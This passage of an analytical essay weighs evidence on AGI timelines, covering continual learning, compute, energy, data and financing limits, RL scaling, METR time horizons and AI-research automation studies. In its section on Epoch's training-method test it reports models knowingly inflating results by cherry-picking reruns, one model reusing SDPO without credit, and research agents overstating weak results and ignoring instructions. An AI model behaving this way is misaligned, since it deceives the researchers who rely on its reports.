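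The exam also doesn't measure how much the agents learned, because its designers did not rerun them with their memories wiped before each series. The software around a model does affect its results. The same six models passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in one harness and 16.8% in another.

Both tests predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and both last far less than six months. They suggest that AI systems learn something useful over a series of related tasks, but much less than they could.

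### Whether a missing method puts AGI far off

Many doubters reason that AGI must learn on the job, that language models cannot, and that AGI is therefore far away. Whether AGI must learn on the job depends on how it is defined. Hendrycks and colleagues require long-term memory for a full score, but a system might meet an economic definition by relying on very good notes. In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, accepted for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new method, but disputed that this makes it far away.

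Alexander estimates how long the world will wait for another advance as big as the transformer, the 2017 network design that made today's language models possible. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. Nine years had passed since the transformer, so his median estimate is nine more.

The other probabilities follow if today is equally likely to fall at any point in the gap between two advances. If the next advance comes $t$ years from now, the gap is $t+9$ years long and the fraction $9/(t+9)$ of it has passed. The wait is at most $t$ years if at least that fraction has passed, so

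$$P(\text{advance within } t \text{ years})=1-\frac{9}{t+9}=\frac{t}{t+9}$$

For three years this gives $3/12$, or 25%, and for nine years it gives 50%. Alexander points out that people who expect language models alone to reach AGI think it will take about three years. The need for a new method is therefore no reason to dismiss AGI as a distant concern.

The answer depends heavily on which past advance counts as comparable. Applying the same formula to other landmarks on Alexander's list gives very different results:

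| Last comparable advance | Years before 2026 | Chance within 3 years | 25% chance by | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering (2024) | 2 | 60% | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 5% | 20 years | 59 years |

A doubter could also apply Lindy's law to catastrophic forgetting itself, which has been a known but unsolved problem for 37 years. The law gives a 7.5% chance of a solution in the next three years. But Alan Turing set the goal of machines that converse in 1950, and in 2016 the same reasoning would have given only an 8% chance of reaching it by 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Lindy's law is a guess to use when all we know is how long we have been waiting, and we know much more than that about AI.

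The formula also covers only the time until a method is invented, and the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT. The same delay would move the 25% point from three years to eight and the median from nine to fourteen. Alexander replies that most of those five years went into scaling up, which companies now have the computing power to do quickly. Some delay still seems likely. Patel notes that two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, even though training a model on problems with checkable answers seems simple in retrospect. A two-year delay would put the 25% point five years away. But the right idea may already be in a published paper that nobody has scaled up, in which case part of the delay has already passed.

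Growth in the number of researchers could shorten the wait. If that number doubles every three years, the field will do slightly more work in the next three years than in the past nine. The chance of an advance in those three years would then be 53%, assuming that it depends only on the amount of research work and that each year of a researcher's work is as productive as the last. Alexander is more cautious because he thinks growth in the number of researchers has historically roughly offset the loss of easy ideas. He also says that the leading companies won't risk pursuing new methods while scaling still works, which means that many of the added researchers are not looking for one.

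If scaling stops working, Alexander expects "a few months of confusion" while companies try the proposals they already have. This is his least supported claim, because it assumes one of those proposals would work. Multi-layer networks and modern deep learning are 43 years apart on his own list, although researchers had far less computing power for most of that time.

AI might also help to find the method. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI systems superintelligent at AI research could design a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as people. One of the people who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* replied similarly to Patel, giving even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028 because AI would by then be speeding up research. Both arguments require AI to do this research without already having the learning ability it is trying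 to develop. That is possible, since models proved famous conjectures in 2026 without learning as an employee does, and researchers can test a new learning algorithm by training a network with it. Whether AI can take over the whole research process is a separate dispute.

Doubters have a better answer to Alexander, which is that AGI may need several advances. LeCun wants world models and planning as well as better learning. Sutton's own research plan has twelve steps. Continual learning is the second, and the later half is about how an agent forms useful abstractions. If AGI needs $k$ independent advances, each with Alexander's odds, then

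$$P_k(t)=\left(\frac{t}{t+9}\right)^{k}$$

If two advances are needed, the chance of having both within three years falls to 6%, and the median wait rises to about 22 years. If three are needed, the chance is 1.6% and the median wait is 35 years.

The advances would probably not be independent, though. Deep learning transformed image recognition, speech recognition and translation within a few years because the same method worked for all three. More researchers, faster chips or help from AI would also speed up work on every missing ability. If a single advance supplied them all, the chance would return to 25%, so a reasonable estimate for two missing abilities is between 6% and 25%. At those odds, AGI in the near term is unlikely, but not so unlikely that it can be ignored.

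Patel accepts the need for a new method but doesn't think AGI is far away. In 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as well and as quickly as a person. He expects large effects when that happens, because copies of one model could do every job in the economy and pool what they learned. Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime of thought takes about $3\times10^{23}$ operations, and in 2025 he expected training runs to reach $10^{27}$ soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. If a new method learned as much as a brain does from the same amount of computing, existing chips could take it far past human ability almost at once. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, expects it to arrive suddenly in this way, whereas Patel thinks companies would release flawed early versions first, which would give the world plenty of warning.

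## Limits on computing power, data, energy and money

Even if present methods could produce AGI, developers might run out of chips, electricity, training text or money first. How much these limits matter depends on how much ability each extra unit of computing adds.

### What scaling buys

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. It became known as the Chinchilla formula, after a model the team built with its help:

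$$L=L_{\min}+\frac{a}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{b}{D^{0.28}}$$

The loss $L$ measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of $-\ln p$ over all tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Even a perfect model would have a loss of $L_{\min}$, about 1.69, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. Training methods have changed since 2022, so the exact numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

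Multiplying the number of parameters by ten divides the size term by $10^{0.34}$, or about 2.2. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. A model ten times larger, trained on the same text, would have a loss of 1.89. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so this reduction of 0.05 requires ten times as much computing. Using ten times as much text as well would halve the part of the loss above the floor, but require a hundred times the original computing.

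A fall of 0.05 can reflect a large improvement on a few tokens, because the loss is an average and many tokens are either easy for any model or impossible to predict. Suppose the whole improvement falls on one token in fifty, such as the number that completes a calculation. The loss on those tokens drops by about 2.3, which makes the right token nearly ten times as probable. A model that gave it a 9% chance would now give it almost 90%. Lower loss also seems to help later training. In a controlled domain, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that loss after pre-training strongly predicts how often a model solves problems at the first attempt after reinforcement learning.

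### Chips, electricity and text

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each input would allow by 2030:

| Input | Largest run in 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Electricity | $2\times10^{28}$ to $2\times10^{30}$ |
| Chips | $10^{29}$ to $5\times10^{30}$ |
| Training data | $6\times10^{28}$ to $2\times10^{32}$ |
| Delays within and between chips | $3\times10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

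Epoch concluded that a training run of $2\times10^{29}$ operations would probably be feasible. That is 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run, roughly the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch expected electricity to run short first, followed by chips.

The estimate assumed that training runs would keep growing about fourfold a year, but the supply of chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The leading companies have grown faster than the supply by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they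 would need all of it by mid-2031. But Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the latest annual growth in computing capacity at only 2.6-fold. At that rate, they would need all of it by late 2029, and after that their computing power could grow only as fast as chip production.

Electricity has been less of an obstacle than Epoch AI expected. Epoch calculated that a training run of $2\times10^{29}$ operations in 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts, roughly 200 times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Epoch's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. OpenAI forecasts that it will have at least 10 gigawatts in 2027, a third of what Epoch had projected for all American AI data centres in 2030, though some of OpenAI's capacity may be abroad.

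Larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI thought companies could add gas or solar plants within three to five years of deciding to. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, it guesses that each further tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year to the time needed to build it. On that basis, the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Longer training runs have also supplied about a third of the growth in training computing since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months, because beyond that it makes more economic sense to wait for better chips and algorithms.

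Human-written text may run out before chips or electricity. Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text exist and that developers will exhaust them between 2026 and 2032. The Chinchilla researchers recommended about 20 training tokens per model parameter. At that ratio, training a model once on all 300 trillion tokens takes about $3\times10^{28}$ operations. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum forecast, calculated that a site being built for OpenAI could train a model with $4\times10^{27}$ operations in 2026, and that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year. At that pace, a single training run could use all of that text by about 2028.

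Developers can postpone a shortage of training text by repeating text, adding images and video, or using text generated by models. They can also shift more of the training to reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own data by attempting tasks. Whether reinforcement learning can replace growth in pre-training depends on how much computing power it needs.

### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

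In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord says he thinks reinforcement learning needs far too much computing power. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, as computing power grows about a hundredfold. The score rose from about 20% to 80% when the extra computing power let the finished model reason for longer, but only from 33% to 66% when it went into more reinforcement learning. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

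Ord then compares this with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more computing than the last, and two earlier estimates suggest that a model would need to reason for about 1,000 times longer to get the same benefit. Ord squares this figure, as before, and concludes that the computing used for reinforcement learning would have to grow a millionfold to match one such step.

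The early gains were cheap because companies started with so little reinforcement learning. If its cost grows from 1% to 10% of the cost of pre-training, the total cost rises by only 9%. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost by $(1+10)/(1+1)=5.5$. In October 2025 Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point and could afford perhaps one more tenfold increase. A millionfold increase would take five years of the world's electricity.

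Readers challenged the size of these numbers in the discussion under *How well does RL scale?*, the forum version of the essay. One of them, whom Ord addresses as Jacob, thought the curve was shallow partly because models write longer answers as training proceeds. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training rounds, 100 times as much computing allows only 10 times as many rounds. Developers could limit this by controlling answer length. Jacob guessed that matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, rather than a million times as much.

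Results also depend on the training method. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that different methods level off at different scores, and that the early part of a run can predict its final score. A better method could therefore reach scores that a worse one would never reach, even with more computing. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law holds for arbitrary tasks, which makes it risky to extend any trend from a mathematics contest over six orders of magnitude.

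Ord also argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, which users pay for each time they use the model. Someone who now spends about a dollar a day on AI would not pay $1,000 a day for the equivalent of one GPT step. One reply was that companies can charge more for a model that can do longer and more valuable tasks. That seems likely for programming, but less so for everyday questions.

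AI improved enormously in the year after Ord wrote, including in mathematics and on ARC Prize's games. This does not refute him, because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they use for each stage of training. The gains may have come from reinforcement learning that needed less computing power than he expected, or from better data and larger pre-training runs. But the improvement does show that overall progress need not slow when one kind of scaling is inefficient.

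### Dettmers and the physics of chips

Ord's argument allows for chips to keep improving. Tim Dettmers, who developed widely used methods for running models at lower numerical precision, denies even that in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). His argument runs:

1. A chip has to move data as well as calculate. Smaller transistors make calculation much cheaper, but they help less with moving data, which costs more the farther it has to travel.
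2. As a result, the performance that AI chips deliver for their price peaked around 2018. Later improvements were one-off changes, such as storing numbers in 16 bits, then 8, then 4.
3. Those changes are nearly exhausted, and better ways to connect chips within a data centre will run out in 2026 or 2027.
4. Equal steps in ability require exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to offset that growth, but no longer can.
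5. Scaling therefore has one or two years left, and AGI will not happen.

Dettmers is right that some of these gains can't be repeated, since a number stored in 4 bits can't be shortened much further. Whether the price of computing has stopped falling is less clear. Epoch estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, although some of that came from the one-off changes on his list.

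The larger gap in the argument is that AI could keep improving after hardware stops, because developers also find ways to get the same ability from less computing. In a newsletter, Epoch AI's best guess is that the training computing needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, though anything from twofold to fiftyfold is plausible. Dettmers replies that the transformer architecture is already close to physically optimal, but many of these savings seem to come from better training data. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 used less pre-training computing than its predecessor.

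Software progress may depend on scaling, though. In one experiment that Epoch describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient at $3\times10^{16}$. If the best ideas help mainly in large models, slower growth in computing power would also slow software progress.

Dettmers argues that biology faces similar limits, because human brains are already as large as our food supply can support. But a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits general intelligence at very low power, which undercuts his view that physics rules out AGI. His argument is about today's chips and how they are used. It also relies on a demanding definition, since he requires an AGI to do physical work and thinks robots for most remaining physical jobs would not be worth building.

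### How much a slowdown would delay

Computing could also keep growing, but at a slower pace. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much this would delay increases in AI's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on training computing multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and that developers improve algorithms by spending computing on experiments. If training and experiments grow at the same rate, then

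$$g_{\text{horizon}}=\gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_{\text{computing}}$$

where each $g$ is an exponential growth rate. A 1% increase in training computing lengthens the horizon by $\gamma$%, and a 1% increase in experimental computing eventually makes algorithms $\lambda/\beta$% more efficient. Whitfill and colleagues put $\gamma$ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$, which gives a multiplier of about 0.9. Halving the growth rate of computing would therefore halve the growth rate of the horizon.

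They checked part of this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are nearly the same but the amount of computing differs. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose with computing in roughly a straight line, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models.

One forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending plans, under which growth in computing power slows after about 2028. AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would have on the old trend. Completing them 80% of the time would come seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

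The first of these dates is already outdated. The forecast assumed that horizons double every seven months, but METR's latest figure is 3.6 months, and public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. A month of work is about 167 hours, so at that pace models would reach the milestone around September 2027, before the predicted slowdown starts.

The faster trend is also evidence against the equation. Horizons began to grow about twice as fast, yet OpenAI's computing grew roughly fourfold in 2025 and Epoch expected about the same in 2026. METR's newer tasks differ from the old ones, which may explain part of the gap. If that doesn't explain all of it, something besides computing must have sped up, perhaps because AI now does some of the research. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left that possibility out of their model.

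### Whether the money will last

The Next Web (2026) reported that by July 2026, analysts expected the largest technology companies to spend about $730 billion on AI infrastructure that year, up from a January forecast of $485 billion. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while the cash their businesses generated was growing 23%. If those trends continued, spending would exceed that cash in about the third quarter of 2026. All five companies remained profitable, but after that point they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their spending.

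Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) judged that lenders were unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic had announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, and investors lent nearly all of it. In the largest deal, a separate company borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments cover the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the lenders' losses. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest tranche with Broadcom's backing, but wanted 8.5% on the riskiest tranche, which Broadcom did not back.

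The Nasdaq Composite then fell 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Later in November the Bank of England warned that AI financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Reuters also reported, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

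Anthropic's deal shows why circular financing is a concern. Broadcom earns money from the chips and also guarantees the loans that pay for them. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom would lose sales just as lenders called on its guarantee. The August judgement that money was not the immediate limit now looks less secure, because it relied on suppliers being much safer than the AI companies they support. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI itself had named investor sentiment as one of the most likely causes of a slowdown.

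It is too early to know whether the fall in share prices has reduced data centre construction. The latest spending figures are from before November, when Anthropic's spending on computing was still growing fourfold a year and had reached nearly $10 billion a quarter. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money, but companies with signed leases and half-built data centres can't easily stop building.

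A market crash does not prove that AI has hit a technical ceiling, although some commentators treat it as proof. In an investment slump, companies would buy less computing even though more would still help, and progress could speed up again when funding returned. At a technical ceiling, extra computing would no longer improve models, so they would disappoint even as spending rose. But the market fell in November 2026, the same month that Levent Alpöge released the Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns and political opposition to data centres, not that models had stopped improving. Technical limits can still contribute to a crash, because investors have good reason to leave if Ord or Dettmers is right that each further gain will cost far more than the last.

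A slump would also take time to have its full effect, because companies keep the chips they already have. If worldwide spending on AI chips stayed at its current level while chips kept becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, the world's stock of AI computing would still quadruple in three years, ignoring chips that wear out. It would grow sixteenfold if new capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year. If spending fell by half and stayed there, the stock would still grow about 2.5-fold over the same period. Under Whitfill and colleagues' equation, slowing the leading companies' growth in computing from fourfold a year to the pace under flat spending would lengthen the doubling time of AI's time horizon from 3.6 months to about eleven.

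## The gap between checkable tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR's doubling times describe tasks that a program can score. Much paid work can't be scored this way. No program can determine whether a research plan is sound or a report answers the right question, and people may need months to find out. Such tasks are open-ended, meaning they require judgement about what to do and when the work is finished.

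Some doubters accept that AI is improving very fast at checkable tasks but expect it to lag at open-ended ones. Their argument runs:

1. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and developers can get huge numbers of reliable scores only where a program does the checking.
2. So models improve fastest at checkable tasks.
3. Skills that models learn on checkable tasks carry over only partly to open-ended ones.
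4. Much valuable work, including much AI research, is open-ended.
5. So AI will take much longer to do that work than its scores on checkable tasks suggest.

Premise 2 has good support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Mathematical proofs are the clearest success, since Lean can check every step. The main dispute is over premise 3, and four studies from the second half of 2026 bear on it.

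### METR's November update

For its human times, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs four hours and another nine, METR counts the job as a six-hour task. It then runs the model six times on each task, scores the results automatically, and looks for runs in which the model gamed the scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits a logistic curve to the results, which has the form

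$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $T_{50}$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

METR could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its earlier tasks, and longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. In November METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones.

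The 27-hour horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time are for the checkable tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. Models were also improving at tasks that are hard to score, but some of those results were still poor. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A count of useful designs can miss progress, because the designs could improve a great deal before staff judged any of them useful.

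The 27-hour figure is less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

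Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it doesn't explain the growth since March 2025, when the best horizon was already about an hour.

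A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and criteria for success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this gap with data from OpenAI and Google about their own use of AI. Naam estimated that the best model on September 1 would have a time horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for work inside the company, which implies that OpenAI's estimate was about 12 minutes. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 27 hours METR measured is for 50% success. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as Claude Opus 4.5's, the 80% horizon is about two and a half hours,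 which is still about 12 times OpenAI's estimate.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole research projects. They used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the main research question, six days, $3,000 in model credit, computing power for experiments and web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

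In a shadow evaluation, as Kirgis and colleagues call it, the agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer review is much less dependable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors' ideas, but rejected them after testing them on small datasets that the agents had made up or picked by hand. They then presented the negative results as substantive findings.

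Small tests can't support such conclusions. If a new method raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 70%, the model will get two more answers right on average in a 20-example test, but chance alone typically shifts the count by about two. A researcher who sees no improvement has therefore learned very little about whether the method works.

Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model credit unspent. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to get feedback from AI reviewers, and over dozens of rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats. They also ignored explicit instructions, including a limit on the paper's length.

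The failures might have come from the harness, an open-source program called OpenClaw, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. They saw nearly all the same failures. The sample is still only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The study also didn't test people over the same six days, and they might have done badly too, since the original research took months. But the agents stopped early with money left, so a lack of time doesn't explain their results.

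### Inventing a training method and choosing experiments

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI with a numerical measure of success. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on AI chips to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the gains from their methods with those from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

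GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, while Fable 5's did not improve performance. Sol's figure rises to 35% if one ignores how much its method slowed training. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best. Scores vary by chance, so the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above that method's true score. The models' private reasoning showed that they knew this would mislead. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing.

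Epoch then tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of SDPO, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original result, so knowing the idea was not enough to reproduce it.

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a broader test from May, gave similar results with older models. In each of its 140 tasks, an agent had to improve one part of a machine-learning system, and the improvement had to work in several settings, not just the one where the agent developed it. Agents were better at tuning existing methods than at inventing new ones, and extra computing power or background information did not solve the problem.

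In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) reached a much more favourable result when they gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the model used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

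### What the agents find difficult

In these results, the models neither succeeded on every checkable task nor failed on all the others. They failed Epoch's task even though it had a numerical score. *TasteVal* tested a kind of research judgement, and the model beat the experts.

A better explanation is that agents struggle to manage a whole project. In *TasteVal*, the researchers supplied the question and a separate agent handled the code. In the other two tests, the agent also had to decide which ideas deserved more time, notice when an approach had failed, and judge whether its results were good enough. It did these things badly and presented weak results as achievements. Feedback was also slow and noisy, because testing a training method requires an expensive run whose score partly depends on luck, while a programmer can test a bug fix in seconds.

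The age of the models may also explain part of the difference. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that attempted the two research papers or tried to invent a training method without having seen SDPO. If efficiency doubles every three months, a model six months older than Opus 5.5 would have been only 0.6 times as efficient as the best experts. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a measured failure is evidence about one model on one date.

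An experiment by Gusev and Bernal Neira suggests that agents can direct some research themselves. They gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field, but no scientific ideas, and told them to keep making useful progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. Until someone does that review, the experiment is better evidence that agents can produce plausible incremental work than that they can judge which results matter.

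Researchers have not yet found a simple rule for what agents do well. Ryan Greenblatt has written that they do best on software tasks that can be verified easily and with few resources, and that need little novel thinking. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several explanations of this kind against transcripts of agents attempting METR's tasks. It found little or no support for any of them, though it attributes this mostly to the limits of the data and the method.

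The four studies support a limited form of premise 3. Agents that code well cannot yet run a good research project, but their ability to choose experiments, which seems to require judgement, has improved as quickly as their coding. This conclusion rests on two papers, one training method and eight research tasks, and a few more studies could easily change it.

### Whether the gap is widening

AI is improving both at checkable tasks and at tasks that need judgement. METR saw progress on tasks that are hard to score. Hong and colleagues report that when an Epoch researcher tried to hand over his own work to AI in February, it failed every task. By October, the best models scored 65% of the marks on a wider set of Epoch's tasks. The two trials used different tasks and standards, so they can't be compared to work out how fast AI is improving.

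The best evidence that the gap is widening comes from Naam, who finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. *TasteVal* is evidence against this, since its measure of experimental efficiency doubled slightly faster than METR's time horizon. But doubling efficiency is not equivalent to doubling task length, so nobody can yet say which kind of ability is growing faster overall.

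A large gap in task length can still be a short delay. If the horizon on real work is $r$ times shorter than on METR's tasks and doubles every $d$ months, the time it needs to reach METR's present figure is

$$\text{delay}=d\,\log_2 r$$

For a twelvefold gap and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay is about 13 months. If AI improves only half as fast on real work, the delay is about 26 months. A large gap today is therefore not enough for doubters to put AGI decades away. They also need AI to improve very slowly on real work, or not at all on some part of it.

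AI can also help with research before its judgement matches a person's, because people can supply the judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR found AI might already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

### Whether judgement can be trained

Premise 1 would matter much less if developers could score open-ended work well. One method is to write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and have a person or an AI model mark each item. Developers can then use the total as the reward in reinforcement learning.

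The grader does not have to be perfect. Suppose a model makes $n$ attempts at a task and the grader picks the one it scores highest. If quality and scores both follow bell curves and the grader's errors are random, the quality of the chosen attempt will on average exceed the model's usual quality by

$$\rho\,m_n\ \text{standard deviations}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores and true quality, and $m_n$ is the average highest value among $n$ random draws from a standard bell curve. For 100 attempts $m_n$ is about 2.5, so a perfect grader would gain 2.5 standard deviations and one with a correlation of 0.5 would gain 1.25.

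Even conference reviewers would be useful graders by this measure. In the NeurIPS experiments, about half of the variation in review scores was subjective. If the other half reflects true quality, the correlation between scores and quality is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, and training on those scores would capture about 71% of the possible gain.

Getting enough scores is difficult. Kirgis and colleagues needed days of expert time for each paper. At two days each, 10,000 reviews would take one expert about 80 working years. AI graders are far cheaper, but a model in training will tend to find and exploit whatever they wrongly reward, so their errors are no longer random and scores can rise while quality falls. For example, a grader that saw only Fable 5's write-up of its training method might have rewarded the model for an improvement that was due to luck.

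The shadow evaluations are some reason for optimism about AI graders, because the AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. Models can evidently recognise some flaws that they fail to avoid in their own work, and training against those criticisms could help. But a reviewer that rejects every draft has not shown that it can recognise a good one. METR's result on philosophical arguments also suggests that models are still worse than people at judging quality in some fields.

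Developers can also turn some kinds of judgement into checkable tasks, as *TasteVal* does by measuring how much computing power a researcher's experiments use. Published papers could supply thousands of similar problems. If each attempt took 3,000 chip-hours, as Epoch allowed, at $2 an hour, 1,000 attempts would cost $6 million, which is small compared with the nearly $10 billion a quarter that Anthropic spends on computing. This approach suits AI research, where many experiments finish within days. It would be much harder to apply to a company merger or a school reform, because the results take years to appear and nobody can rerun the decision to test another choice.

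## Whether AI research can speed itself up without limit

Suppose AI could do all of AI research, including the parts that need judgement. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, argued that progress would then run away:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
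3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which could design better ones still.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

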